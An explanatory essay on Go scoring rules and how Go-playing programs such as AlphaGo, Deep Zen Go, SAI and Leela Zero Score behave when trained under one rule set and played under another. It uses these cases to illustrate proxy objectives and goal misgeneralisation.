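# Whether an AI system trained under one set of rules can play by another, and what this shows about specifying goals

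## The rules of Go, the parts of a Go program, and the question

Go is a two-player board game from East Asia that millions of people play today. Computer programs overtook the strongest human players in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one. According to Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

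Such programs learn by training under one fixed rule set, which defines the legal moves, how a game ends and how it is scored. People play Go under several rule sets, including those of the Go associations of China, Japan and Korea. These three use two ways of counting the score, which nearly always produce the same winner. A program can therefore train under one rule set and play an opponent under another, as the Japanese program Deep Zen Go did in 2017. Anyone with the game record can check move by move which way of counting the program's play would suit.

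What a program does in that position matters beyond Go, because anyone who trains an AI system has to reward something measurable, and that is often only close to what they want. Two scoring rules that agree in almost every game and differ by a point in the rest are a small, simple example of this mismatch.

### How a game goes

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. The 361 intersections are called points. A stone never moves to another point, as the Nihon Ki-in's *How to Play Go* explains, but it can be captured and removed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones,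 while capturing one in the corner takes two.

A move may not recreate an earlier position, which stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. Rule sets differ on how far back this rule applies. Most also forbid a move that removes the player's own stones.

A chain that encloses two separate empty points can never be captured. The opponent would have to fill both points, but can place only one stone per turn, and a stone in either point alone would have no liberties. Players call such a chain alive. Stones are dead if they are still on the board but both players accept that they could not avoid capture. Players usually don't spend moves capturing them.

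A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Passing early wastes a turn, so players normally pass only at the end, when neither sees anything left to gain. Two passes in a row end the game. The players then agree on which stones are dead, take them off the board and count the score. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese. The half point prevents ties. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

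### Area, territory and a rule set for computers

Under area scoring, used in China, a player's score is the number of their living stones plus the empty points those stones surround. Under territory scoring, used in Japan and Korea, a player's score is the number of empty points they surround plus the stones they have captured, including the opponent's dead stones left on the board at the end, while their own living stones earn nothing. The Nihon Kiin's *Japanese Rules of Go* (1989) describe the game as a contest over who "can take more territory".

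During most of the game this makes little practical difference, because players get more area by surrounding more territory. It matters near the end, in moves that look pointless to a beginner. There are often a few neutral points between the two territories that neither player surrounds. A stone on one of them is worth a point under area scoring but nothing under territory scoring. *Area Rules*, a comparison of Go rule sets, lists this first among the differences between the two systems. A stone placed inside a player's own secure territory loses a point under territory scoring, but it doesn't change the score under area scoring, because the stone counts the same as the empty point it replaces.

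| A late move, if the opponent then passes | Effect on the player's lead, area scoring | Effect on the player's lead, territory scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone on a neutral point | +1 | 0 |
| Stone inside one's own secure territory | 0 | −1 |
| Hopeless stone inside the opponent's territory | 0 | −1 |

Disputes about dead stones are also harder to settle when playing inside one's own territory loses points. Under Chinese rules, players who disagree can keep playing and capture the stones without losing points. Under Japanese rules the capturing moves would lose points, so the players must work out what would happen in hypothetical play and then restore the board. This is awkward for a computer, so KataGo (2021), a strong Go program that supports both methods, adds two clean-up phases to the game for territory scoring only.

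Programmers often avoid the trouble by using the Tromp-Taylor rules, an area-scoring rule set that a computer can apply without judging which stones are dead. Tromp and Taylor set it out in ten numbered rules in *The game of Go*. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. After two consecutive passes, each player scores one point for each of their own stones on the board and one for each empty point that reaches only their colour. Every stone left on the board counts as alive, including those a human would call dead.

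*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta handout, uses a board with two rows and three columns to show how much that last provision can matter. Black has two stones, which fill the middle column, and White has one stone in the left column. The two empty points on the right reach only Black. The empty point on the left reaches both colours, so it counts for neither player. If both players pass, Black has four points and White has one, so Black wins by three. If the players first agree that the white stone is dead and remove it, all six points are Black's and the margin is six. A program that plays by the bare Tromp-Taylor rules therefore has to capture dead stones itself or go without the points. Tromp and Taylor allow human players to remove dead stones by agreement as a shortcut.

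Taylor counts four differences between Chinese and Japanese rules: scoring, repeated positions, moves that remove one's own stones, and the placement of the extra stones a weaker player receives as a handicap. A rule set could mix the Chinese and Japanese versions freely, which gives sixteen combinations, but he considers only the scoring difference crucial. He includes in it all the rules about passing and ending the game.

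### From one score to the other

The British Go Association's *American Go Association Rules* argues that the two scores agree exactly when both players have placed the same number of stones. The argument below extends this to unequal numbers of stones, which shows how far apart the two scores can be in general.

Every stone that Black has placed is either still on the board or lost, where lost means captured in play or removed as dead at the end. So Black's stones on the board equal Black's moves minus Black's lost stones, and the same holds for White. A move here means a stone placed, and passes do not count. Adding each player's territory and subtracting White's total from Black's gives the area lead:

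Black's area lead = (Black's moves − Black's lost stones + Black's territory) − (White's moves − White's lost stones + White's territory)

Under territory scoring Black gets Black's territory plus White's lost stones, and White gets White's territory plus Black's lost stones. All four of those quantities are already in the line above, with the right signs. Collecting them leaves only the moves over:

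Black's area lead = Black's territory lead + Black's moves − White's moves

In an ordinary game the last two terms differ by at most one, since Black starts and the players alternate. They are equal if White placed the last stone, and Black has made one more move if Black did. This assumes that there is no handicap, which would give Black extra stones at the start, and that nobody passes early and leaves their side a stone short. The sum also assumes that the board has no position of shared life, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones first, because area rules count surrounded points in such a standoff and Japanese rules do not.

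If a finished board has 184 points of area for Black and 177 for White, Black leads by 7. The two areas cover all 361 points on the board, so no neutral points remain.

| Rules | Who placed the last stone | Black's lead before komi | Komi | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | Either player | 7 | 7.5 | White wins by half a point |
| Japanese | White | 7 | 6.5 | Black wins by half a point |
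| Japanese | Black | 6 | 6.5 | White wins by half a point |

The stones on the board are the same in all three rows. If Black placed the last stone, territory scoring takes a point off Black's lead, but the Japanese komi is also a point smaller, so the two changes cancel out. If White placed it, only the komi changes, so Black wins instead of White.

The choice of rule set rarely changes the winner. On a full board the two areas add up to 361, an odd number, so the area lead is always odd, as the British Go Association also points out. Whoever moved last, Black loses under both rule sets with a lead of 5 and wins under both with a lead of 9. On boards that meet the assumptions above, the winner depends on the rule set only when Black leads by exactly 7 and White has placed the last stone.

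Under the American Go Association's rules, a player who passes gives the opponent a stone, which counts as a prisoner, and White must pass last. With those stones included, the two ways of counting always agree. Taylor thinks the Americans had in effect moved to Chinese rules and could not quite admit it.

### The parts of a Go program

Game programs have long combined two functions, as Plaat describes. One looks ahead through possible moves, and the other scores each position reached by how good it is. Alan Turing proposed this design for chess in 1952, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world chess champion in 1997. The design took longer to succeed in Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at a typical turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). That is too many to search exhaustively, so modern programs train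 neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. AlphaGo Zero, the version that DeepMind published in 2017, is a good example because it used so little besides the rules.

The policy network proposes moves by taking a position as input and assigning a probability to every possible move, including a pass. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human experts, while AlphaGo Zero's learned without human games. A policy network can play surprisingly well on its own. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 3,055 when it always played the move its network rated most probable, without looking ahead. The earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144 using its full system. No part of the policy network computes a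 score, so anything it contains about scoring is implicit in the probabilities it assigns to moves.

The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. It learns from finished games labelled only with the winner, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty get the same label. AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win if play continues as it did in the training games, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) warns against reading its output as an outright prediction of the winner. The estimate also depends on the scoring rule used to label those games. AlphaGo Zero combined policy and value in a single network with two outputs. Its input was the stones on the board, the recent history and whose turn it was, so a change from area to territory scoring would not appear in the input.

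Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before moving. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that the policy network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that it has explored little. When the line reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into its record for every move along the way. Then it starts again from the current position. Each pass counts as a visit to the moves along its line, and the program finally plays the move with the most visits. In training, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If a line reaches the end of the game, ordinary scoring code computes the winner, so the program needs no estimate. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point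 gap means the stronger player wins three games in four.

Self-play is training on games that the program plays against itself. DeepMind says AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play. For every position in every game, the training process adjusted the network to make its proposed moves more like the ones that search had ranked highest, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network made the next round of search stronger, which gave the network better moves to copy. After 4.9 million games and about three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

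Silver and colleagues scored AlphaGo Zero's self-play games by Tromp-Taylor rules because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. They scored the evaluation and tournament games by Chinese rules. AlphaGo Zero was thus trained under one rule set and tested under another, and it played very well. This is weak evidence about rule changes in general, since both rule sets use area scoring and give the same result once the players have dealt with the dead stones.

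### What can happen when the rules change

Suppose a program like this plays under territory scoring with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. The scoring code is easy to replace, but replacing it does not change the networks, whose weights were shaped by millions of results under the old rule. The design alone does not make it obvious what the whole program will then do.

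The system might lose its skill. Its play would then get worse everywhere, including the opening and the middle of the game, where the two scoring rules nearly always favour the same moves. It would start losing to opponents it used to beat, by margins far larger than the point or so that separates the two scores.

The program might keep its skill but pursue the old objective. To "pursue" an objective means only that the program's moves are the ones that do well by that measure; it implies nothing about wants or awareness. The program would look as strong as ever until the two rule sets called for different moves, and then it would play the move that suits the old rules. Suppose it was trained under Chinese rules and is now playing White under Japanese rules, with a choice of two plans near the end of the game. A safe plan leads to the board of 184 to 177 with White placing the last stone.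 A risky plan might gain a few points or lose many. The safe plan wins by half a point under the Chinese count, so there is no reason to gamble, but it loses by half a point under the Japanese count, which makes the gamble White's only chance. A program still playing by the Chinese count would choose the safe plan and lose. As Black, it would make the opposite mistake and take big risks in a game it had already won.

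Or it might keep its skill and pursue the new objective. Its opening and middle game would look the same as in the previous case, but in the position above it would gamble as White and play safe as Black. Near the end of a game, it would no longer give up a point of territory for a neutral point.

A distinguishing case is a situation in which two objectives call for different behaviour, and only such cases can show whether a program is following the old objective or the new one. Win rate is a poor guide, because the rule set so seldom decides the winner that a program could follow the wrong scoring rule for a whole tournament and still win nearly every game. A single odd move proves little either, because strong programs also make plain mistakes. The better test is to give the same program the same position many times under each rule set and see whether its choice changes when the correct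 move does. The result may also depend on the stage of the game. Near the end, search can reach finished games, which the code scores under the new rules, but forty moves earlier it depends almost entirely on a value network trained under the old rules.

The word "objective" has so far had several meanings, which need separate names. The training objective is the quantity that training rewards. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, a win under Tromp-Taylor rules earned +1 and a loss earned −1. The intended objective is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, such as winning a Japanese tournament under Japanese rules. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective, either because the designers chose it or because the system picked it up in training. Tromp-Taylor scoring was a proxy that the designers chose, and it was a good one for games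 under Chinese rules.

A proxy can also arise without anyone choosing it. A program trained under the right rule might still come to favour something that merely accompanied winning in its training games, and no score from those games would reveal this. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations. The White player that settles for 184 to 177 under Japanese rules fits that description, though its training included no games under territory scoring and its network has no input that could indicate that kind of scoring. Whether this counts as learning the wrong goal, or only as never having been given the right one, depends on what information the program had and how it used that information.

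## What happens when only the scoring rule is changed

A Go program with new scoring code and an old value network evaluates games under two sets of rules. How the search combines its estimates determines which set decides a move. DeepMind published how the first AlphaGo combined its estimates in 2016. A year later Hideki Kato, one of the developers of Deep Zen Go, told other programmers what went wrong when his team entered a program trained on Chinese rules in a Japanese tournament.

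### How search combines its estimates

*Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* points out that AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates each new position with the value network alone. The first AlphaGo also evaluated positions by playing games out to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two kinds of evaluation are combined.

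At each turn in a line of play, the search adds an exploration bonus to each move's average estimate so far and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to the probability that the policy network gives the move, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often.

At the end of the line, the program evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives a number v between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. A much simpler and faster policy then plays both sides until the game is over, and the scoring code returns z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Programmers call such a played-out game a rollout. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two numbers:

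V = (1 − λ)v + λz

DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so the value network and the rollout counted equally. The program averages V into its record for every move along the line, so after many visits a move's average is

Q = (1 − λ) × (average of v) + λ × (average of z)

where the averages cover every position that the search evaluated after going through that move.

The two estimates have different weaknesses. The rollout policy picks a move in 2 microseconds and matched human experts' choices 24% of the time, while the policy network takes 3 milliseconds and matched them 57% of the time. A rollout therefore gives the exact result of a badly played game, whereas the value network roughly estimates how a well-played game would end. On a single machine, AlphaGo was rated 2,177 with the value network alone, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,890 with both. The version that weighted the two estimates equally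 won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

### New scoring code, old value network

The scoring code decides who wins each rollout during play. It also decided who won the 30 million self-play games used to train the value network, which learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. Changing the scoring code changes the rollout result, z, from the next rollout onwards, but it doesn't change the value network's prediction, v.

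As in AlphaGo Zero, nothing in the network's input indicates the change, because the input leaves out the komi, the scoring method and the number of stones captured so far. In its own tests, DeepMind gave weaker programs extra stones as a handicap. Standard handicap rules drop the komi, but the team had to keep it at 7.5 because they had trained the value network only for that komi.

Suppose the program is playing White under Japanese rules and faces the earlier choice between the safe plan that leads to the 184–177 board and the risky one. The value network still estimates the chance of winning under Chinese rules with 7.5 komi, while the new code scores the rollouts under Japanese rules with 6.5 komi.

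| Invented figures, from White's side | Average v (old rules) | Average z (new rules) | Q with λ = 0.5 | Q as a chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe plan | +0.80 | −0.40 | +0.20 | 60% |
| Risky plan | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 47.5% |

The program chooses the safe plan and shows a 60% chance of winning. The rollouts alone would give that plan a 30% chance and the risky plan 45%. But the value network rates the safe plan higher by a larger margin, so the combined estimate is higher for the wrong plan. The rollouts would need a weight above about 0.73 to reverse the choice. They give the safe plan a 30% chance rather than zero because the fast policy plays badly for both sides, and White sometimes gets the missing point back.

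More search doesn't remove the error. Extra rollouts make the average of z more precise, but extra value estimates are still based on the old scoring rule. The search does better near the end of the game, when rollouts are short and nearly always reach the right result. If every rollout of the safe plan ended in a loss, its Q would fall to −0.10 and the risky plan would overtake it, but by then it is usually too late to gamble.

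AlphaGo Zero would do worse here because it doesn't use rollouts. Its Q is the average of v, so it would rate the safe plan at 90% until the search reached finished games.

### Deep Zen Go in Osaka

The World Go Championship took place in Osaka from 21 to 23 March 2017. Nihon Ki-in's *The World Go Championship in Osaka!* presents it as the first international tournament in which leading players from Japan, China and Korea would compete with a computer program. The program, Deep Zen Go (Zen) by Yoji Ojima and Kato, had just lost the final of a 29-program tournament to FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent. Power (2017), in *The Power Report*, describes both finalists as being of top professional level.

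All four contestants played each other once. The results page *World Go Championship 2017* lists these games for Zen:

| Date | Opponent | Zen's colour | Result | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 March | Mi Yuting, China | White | Zen resigned | 283 |
| 22 March | Park Junghwan, Korea | White | Zen resigned | 347 |
| 23 March | Iyama Yuta, Japan | Black | Iyama resigned | 235 |

News reports agree with this account. American Go E-Journal's *Park Jeong Hwan 9P and Mi Yuting 9P win first round* (2017) reports that Mi won on the opening day, and a later American Go E-Journal report (2018) gives the final records as Park 3–0, Mi 2–1, Zen 1–2 and Iyama 0–3.

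The explanation comes from a mailing list for Go programmers. Morawiecki (2017), in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, wrote that professionals thought Zen had fought well against Mi, but that its estimates of its chances still seemed wrong. At one point in the endgame it showed an 84% chance of winning when it was already fairly clearly two or three points behind. Kato replied that his team had trained the value network with Chinese rules and 7.5 komi, and that using it with Japanese rules and 6.5 komi would cause some error in close games. They had known this beforehand but put off correcting it because the fix was not easy and they expected such games to be very rare.

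For the game against Park the next day, the team set Zen's komi to 5.5, a point below the real figure. Kato said only that this seemed to work, but AlphaGo's formula suggests why someone might try it. The setting could not affect the value network, so it presumably applied to the rollouts. If the value network gives White a point too many and the rollouts give White a point too few, weighting them equally roughly cancels the two errors, since the average of 7.5 and 5.5 is 6.5. The correction is crude because a point of komi doesn't always change the chance of winning by the same amount, and the errors cancel only if Zen weighted the two estimates about equally.

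Zen still lost. Morawiecki said it was ahead until it started giving away points in the endgame, and asked whether komi was to blame again. Kato did not think so. Zen had evaluated three black stones near the upper left as dead, although White could not capture them. Once the search uncovered the mistake, Zen made several bad moves in White's own territory. Kato attributed these to the horizon effect, in which a program makes moves that only push a loss beyond the depth of its search. The value network then rated some white stones as safe because their shape resembled a shared-life standoff. The rollouts did not help because capturing those stones took many moves.

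Kato also reran Zen from move 234, where the strange moves had begun, giving it two minutes to think. It chose a normal-looking move every time. The search tree in the real game had been much larger, and he suggested that Zen had found the false standoff deep in that tree and played towards what looked like a certain win. If he was right, more search made the play worse, because search favours the positions with the highest estimates, including those that are overestimated.

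Zen's win over Iyama was less eventful. In *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017*, the forum thread where seigenblues (2017) quoted Kato's explanation, another user relayed a comment by the professional Michael Redmond, who put Zen about ten points ahead towards the end. That lead was too large for a point of komi to matter.

### What a one-point error can explain

Kato's account of the Mi game is plausible, but it explains only part of the reported error. Suppose White is d points behind under Japanese rules with 6.5 komi, so that Black's territory lead is d + 6.5. On an ordinary finished board, Black's area lead is one point larger than this if Black placed the last stone, and the same if White did. Chinese komi gives White one more point than Japanese komi, so under Chinese rules White is behind by d points in the first case and d − 1 in the second.

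A White player who is 2.5 points behind by the Japanese count is still at least 1.5 points behind by the Chinese one. If Zen was two or three points down when it showed 84%, a perfect evaluation under Chinese rules would also have shown it losing, so the difference in rules can't explain the whole error. The value network may have been imprecise about small margins, or Zen may have misread a group, as it did the next day. The observers may also have miscounted. Kato wrote his reply too soon after the game to have examined it closely, and he didn't claim to have.

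By December 2017, people's memories of the episode already differed. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, lightvector recalled that Zen had gone wrong several times in close Japanese games because its developers had trained the value network only under area scoring. Bill Spight, who has designed Go rule sets, replied that as far as he remembered, without checking, the trouble was the komi, even though Zen used the correct 6.5 to score its rollouts. Kato had mentioned both the rules and the komi, and their effects can be separated for finished boards that meet the earlier assumptions.

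| Change from Chinese rules with 7.5 komi | Finished boards on which the winner changes |
| --- | --- |
| Komi becomes 6.5, area scoring stays | Black leads by 7 on area |
| Territory scoring comes in, komi stays at 7.5 | None |
| Both | Black leads by 7 on area and White placed the last stone |

Spight's version fits the arithmetic better. The lower komi creates the disagreement, which territory scoring partly removes. In the 2017 forum thread, he estimated that Black would win under Japanese rules in about half of the games with a lead of 7.

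The table doesn't cover the moves that lead to such a board, though, and a change in scoring alone can affect those moves. A program that follows the Chinese count could place stones in its own territory, which doesn't lower its score under area scoring but could lose it several points under territory scoring. Kato had a different explanation for Zen's bad moves in its own territory against Park, although they resemble this mistake.

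Zen kept its general skill. It beat Iyama and led Park until late in the game, and Redmond rated its opening and middle game at top professional level. The loss to Park looks like a local failure of skill rather than of objective. Stones that White cannot capture are alive under either rule set, so the same misreading would have hurt Zen under Chinese rules.

Zen's loss to Mi may have been partly a failure of objective. Kato's description of how his team built Zen leaves no doubt that its value network estimated the chance of winning a slightly different game from the one on the board. However, the reports identify no move that the mismatch changed. An 84% estimate in a losing position is a symptom, but it matters only if it leads to a different move. To find out whether it did, someone would have to take the positions in which Zen showed 84%, run it with the old value network and with one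 trained for Japanese rules, and compare the moves. Kato's experiment on the Park game doesn't settle this, because it varied the search and kept the network the same. The mismatch probably made Zen overconfident against Mi, but whether it caused the loss remains open.

### Why the rare cases become common

Kato's team ignored the mismatch because so few games seemed likely to end on the critical margin. Ingo Althöfer, replying to Morawiecki on the mailing list, gave a reason to expect more of them. Some years earlier he had run experiments with Monte Carlo search in two-player games whose rules allowed both sides to win, each by its own criterion, and found that this happened "rather often". He gave the example of a Go game in which Black assumes a komi of 5.5 and White assumes 7.5. Black would then often finish 6 or 7 points ahead on the board, which is a win for Black at 5.5 and for White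 at 7.5. He didn't give the frequencies or say which games he had used, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing from a larger margin. If Black is heading for a lead of 12 in Althöfer's example, White is losing by its own count and takes risks, while Black gives up points for safety. White's gambles sometimes fail, but the lead shrinks when they work. If Black is heading for a lead of 2, Black takes the risks and White gives up the points. Once the expected lead is 6 or 7, both programs show a win and neither has a reason to change course. Both players therefore push the game towards the margins where their rules disagree about the winner, and it ends there more often than the spread of margins in ordinary games would suggest. Althöfer also thought such programs might be good at finding compromises when the interests of two parties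 are not directly opposed.

Zen's human opponents knew the real komi, so only Zen was playing by the wrong one. The danger was still greater when Zen played White. A program that is well ahead as White can trade away points until, by its own count, it leads by only half a point. If that count includes one point of komi too many, the program is actually half a point behind, and its opponent is content with the result.

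When the program plays Black, the error has the opposite sign. On the critical margin, both players would appear to be losing by their own counts, so both would take risks and the game would tend to move away from that margin. Zen was playing White in both of its losses, which fits this pattern. But it played only three games, each against a different opponent, so we can't separate the effect of colour from other factors, and nobody reported that either loss was heading for a half-point result.

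AlphaGo never faced the problem. Althöfer remarked that DeepMind had been clever to play both the European champion, Fan Hui, and Lee Sedol under Chinese rules, and Silver and colleagues confirm that the Fan Hui games used Chinese rules with 7.5 komi. According to lightvector, DeepMind never tried AlphaGo under territory scoring. Two months after the Osaka tournament, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point, as Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) reported. AlphaGo had White and 7.5 komi, so Black led by exactly 7 before komi, the one lead at which Chinese and Japanese rules can produce different winners. This margin does occur in serious play, though one game doesn't establish how often.

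### Which part of the program holds the objective

In a program like AlphaGo, no single part holds the objective. After the change of rules, the scoring code applies the new rule and the value network reflects the old one, and the program's moves depend on both. The weight λ doesn't settle how much influence each has. For two candidate moves A and B, the difference in their averages is

Q(A) − Q(B) = (1 − λ) × (difference in average v) + λ × (difference in average z)

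so the source that separates the two moves more sharply has the greater say. If the value network rated both moves the same, the rollouts would decide even with a small weight. A program with λ at 0.5 could therefore follow the new rule in one position and the old rule in the next.

A programmer could set λ to 1 and evaluate positions by correctly scored rollouts alone. This would remove the old rule from the evaluation, but it would also remove most of what the value network had learned about playing well, because the same weights contain both and they can't simply be separated. AlphaGo's rollouts-only variant lost at least 95% of its games to the half-and-half version. A strong program that is wrong by a point would have a much better chance of winning a Japanese tournament than a weak one that counts correctly, even if Althöfer's effect makes the one-point cases several times more common.

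The obvious remedy is to train a new value network. When Morawiecki asked Kato whether this meant starting from scratch, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto answered that the training was easy and meant letting a program run in the background for two to four weeks. He said the hard part was getting suitable games. Another participant proposed keeping the old self-play games and recalculating the winners with a different komi, since the policy network doesn't use the komi to choose its moves.

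Pascutto was sceptical. He asked whether a player half a point behind shouldn't play differently from one half a point ahead, and whether a policy network alone could be accurate enough to pass first at exactly the right time under Japanese rules. Relabelling the games corrects the winners without changing the moves. If White was half a point ahead under the old rule but is half a point behind under the new one, White still plays safe to the end. A value network trained on such games would learn who wins under the new rule when both players behave as if the old one applied.

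How much the policy network reflects the old scoring rule depends on its training. The policy network in AlphaGo's search learned to imitate human players on an internet server, and DeepMind never rewarded it for winning. DeepMind used another version, trained by self-play, to generate games for training the value network, but the imitation-trained network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. DeepMind also left passes out of the human data, so the network learned nothing from those games about when to stop playing, which is where area and territory scoring differ most. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned from searches guided by value estimates, all under one scoring rule. Correcting the value estimates for a new rule would still leave that program with move proposals learned under the old one.

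## Training to win as a stand-in for training to play well

AlphaGo's value network learned from games labelled only with the winner. That is the right label for a tournament under Chinese rules, where only winning counts. But people also use Go programs to find the best move, to learn, and to give weaker players a game with extra stones. For these uses they usually want the program to try to win every point it can, so a win is a proxy for good play, and the proxy can fail even when the rules stay the same.

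### Why not reward the margin

DeepMind gave the same reward for every win, whatever the margin, in AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi. Programmers avoided rewarding the margin, even though it carries more information than the result alone. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Search averages the values of many positions, so if the margin were rewarded, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

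| Move (invented figures) | Chance of winning | Expected margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary defence | 99% | +12 |
| Over-cautious defence | 99% | +5 |
| Invasion | 93% | +16 |

Most human players would choose the ordinary defence. A program that maximises the expected margin invades, and loses seven games in a hundred instead of one. A program that maximises its chance of winning rejects the invasion, but it may choose either the ordinary defence or the over-cautious one, because the seven-point difference between them does not affect its chance of winning.

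Another argument is that a program that learns from scores might train erratically, because one point can change the winner. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) call the view that score rewards don't work "folklore". They say they found no published evidence for it, which is why they ran the experiment described below.

### Points a winner doesn't need

Search makes the system even less sensitive to the score. When every sensible move has an estimated 99% chance of winning, the exploration bonus largely determines which one is chosen. That bonus depends on the policy network, which was trained to copy earlier searches that had just as little basis for choosing between such moves. Training does not correct moves that waste points in a won game.

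Go players noticed this in AlphaGo's games, many of which it won by small margins. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap*, tried to measure it. They couldn't get AlphaGo, so they compared Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, with SAI, their own modification of Leela Zero, on a 9-by-9 board. Each played 200 games as White against the same weak network, with SAI set to seek a high score. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. They put Leela Zero's average margin at 6.3 points and SAI's at 16.0, and found no wasteful moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

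The two programs had different networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. In another of the team's experiments, three strong SAI networks played White against the same weak opponent. When they aimed only to win, their average margin was 7.5 points, close to Leela Zero's. With the score-seeking setting, it rose to 16.6. The same networks can evidently take far more points than they do when they aim only to win.

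Wasting points rarely loses a game, but Althöfer's observation about narrow wins suggests that it makes more games close enough that the winner depends on the rule set.

Handicap games are harder for a program trained only to win. The stronger player takes White and starts far behind, so every move appears to lose and the program has no basis for choosing among them. A post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo's developer worked, describes AlphaZero-type programs as behaving "extremely poorly" in this situation. A human teacher would keep the game close and wait for mistakes, which requires preferring to be 20 points behind rather than 40.

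### SAI and the imaginary komi

SAI keeps the win as its training signal but asks for more than one number. Its network estimates the chance of winning at any komi, using an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(α + k + x)</sup>)

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, and k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. β measures how settled the score is, and a high β makes the curve steep. The last term, x, is an imaginary bonus that the program can add to its score or subtract from it.

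Suppose β is 1 and a player leads by 8 points after komi. With no bonus, the formula gives the player a 99.97% chance of winning. A move that wastes two points lowers this to 99.75%, a difference that search could easily miss. If the program subtracts 8 points from the player's lead before applying the formula, the same move lowers the chance from 50% to 12%.

Each game has one winner at one komi, which isn't enough to learn two parameters. Morandin and colleagues therefore restarted some training games from mid-game positions, with the komi reset so that the network estimated even chances of winning. The network then trained on lopsided positions that had arisen naturally, with a komi that let either side win.

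In play, two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, control the pretence. At 0 the program uses the real komi, and at 1 it uses the komi that would make the current position even. When λ and μ differ, it averages the chance of winning over the komi values between the two settings. The results below are averages over the three strong networks playing White. "Mild" means λ = 0.5 and μ = 0, and "strong" means λ = 1 and μ = 0.5.

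| Opponent | Score-seeking | Games won | Average winning margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of itself | None | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| Copy of itself | Mild, when its chance is above 70% | 66.2% | 16.2 |
| Copy of itself | Strong, always | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| Weak network | None | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Weak network | Mild, when its chance is above 50% | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| Weak network | Strong, when its chance is above 50% | 90.7% | 36.2 |

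Against the weak network, gaining the first ten points did not measurably reduce the program's win rate, but gaining about eighteen more lowered it by seven percentage points. Against an equal opponent, seeking points all the time lowered the win rate substantially. The effect was worse for Black, who won 30% of games without it and under 1% with the strong setting. A program that treats the game as level when it is behind overestimates its chances of winning and chooses its moves accordingly.

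The same pretence can help against a much weaker opponent. The team had the three strong networks play White against the weak one, with two black stones already on the board and a komi of 6.5. Without it, two of the three won under 5% of these games, and setting λ to 0.5 raised their win rates to 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network didn't improve, and raising λ to 1 brought no further gain.

SAI also won all three games against Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese 6-dan professional. The team turned off score-seeking for that match because they wanted to win, and they suspected that SAI wasted points once it was ahead.

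A network like this can be switched from 7.5 komi to 6.5 by changing one number, which would have removed the komi part of Zen's problem in Osaka. That change doesn't help with territory scoring, because α estimates the lead under area scoring.

### Training on the score itself

Pasqualini and colleagues made the more radical change. Their program, Leela Zero Score, learned to predict the final score difference on a 9-by-9 board, and its search maximised that prediction instead of the chance of winning. The team stopped training after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 rounds in a row had failed to produce a better network.

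The program learned to play properly but stopped improving early. For most of its training it was rated about 1,500 points below SAI, a gap at which the weaker program wins about one game in 5,600. Switching to a larger network after 900,000 games brought no real improvement. The program also played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, and lost 14, though it was clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions it often attacked for more points when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it lost the game as a result.

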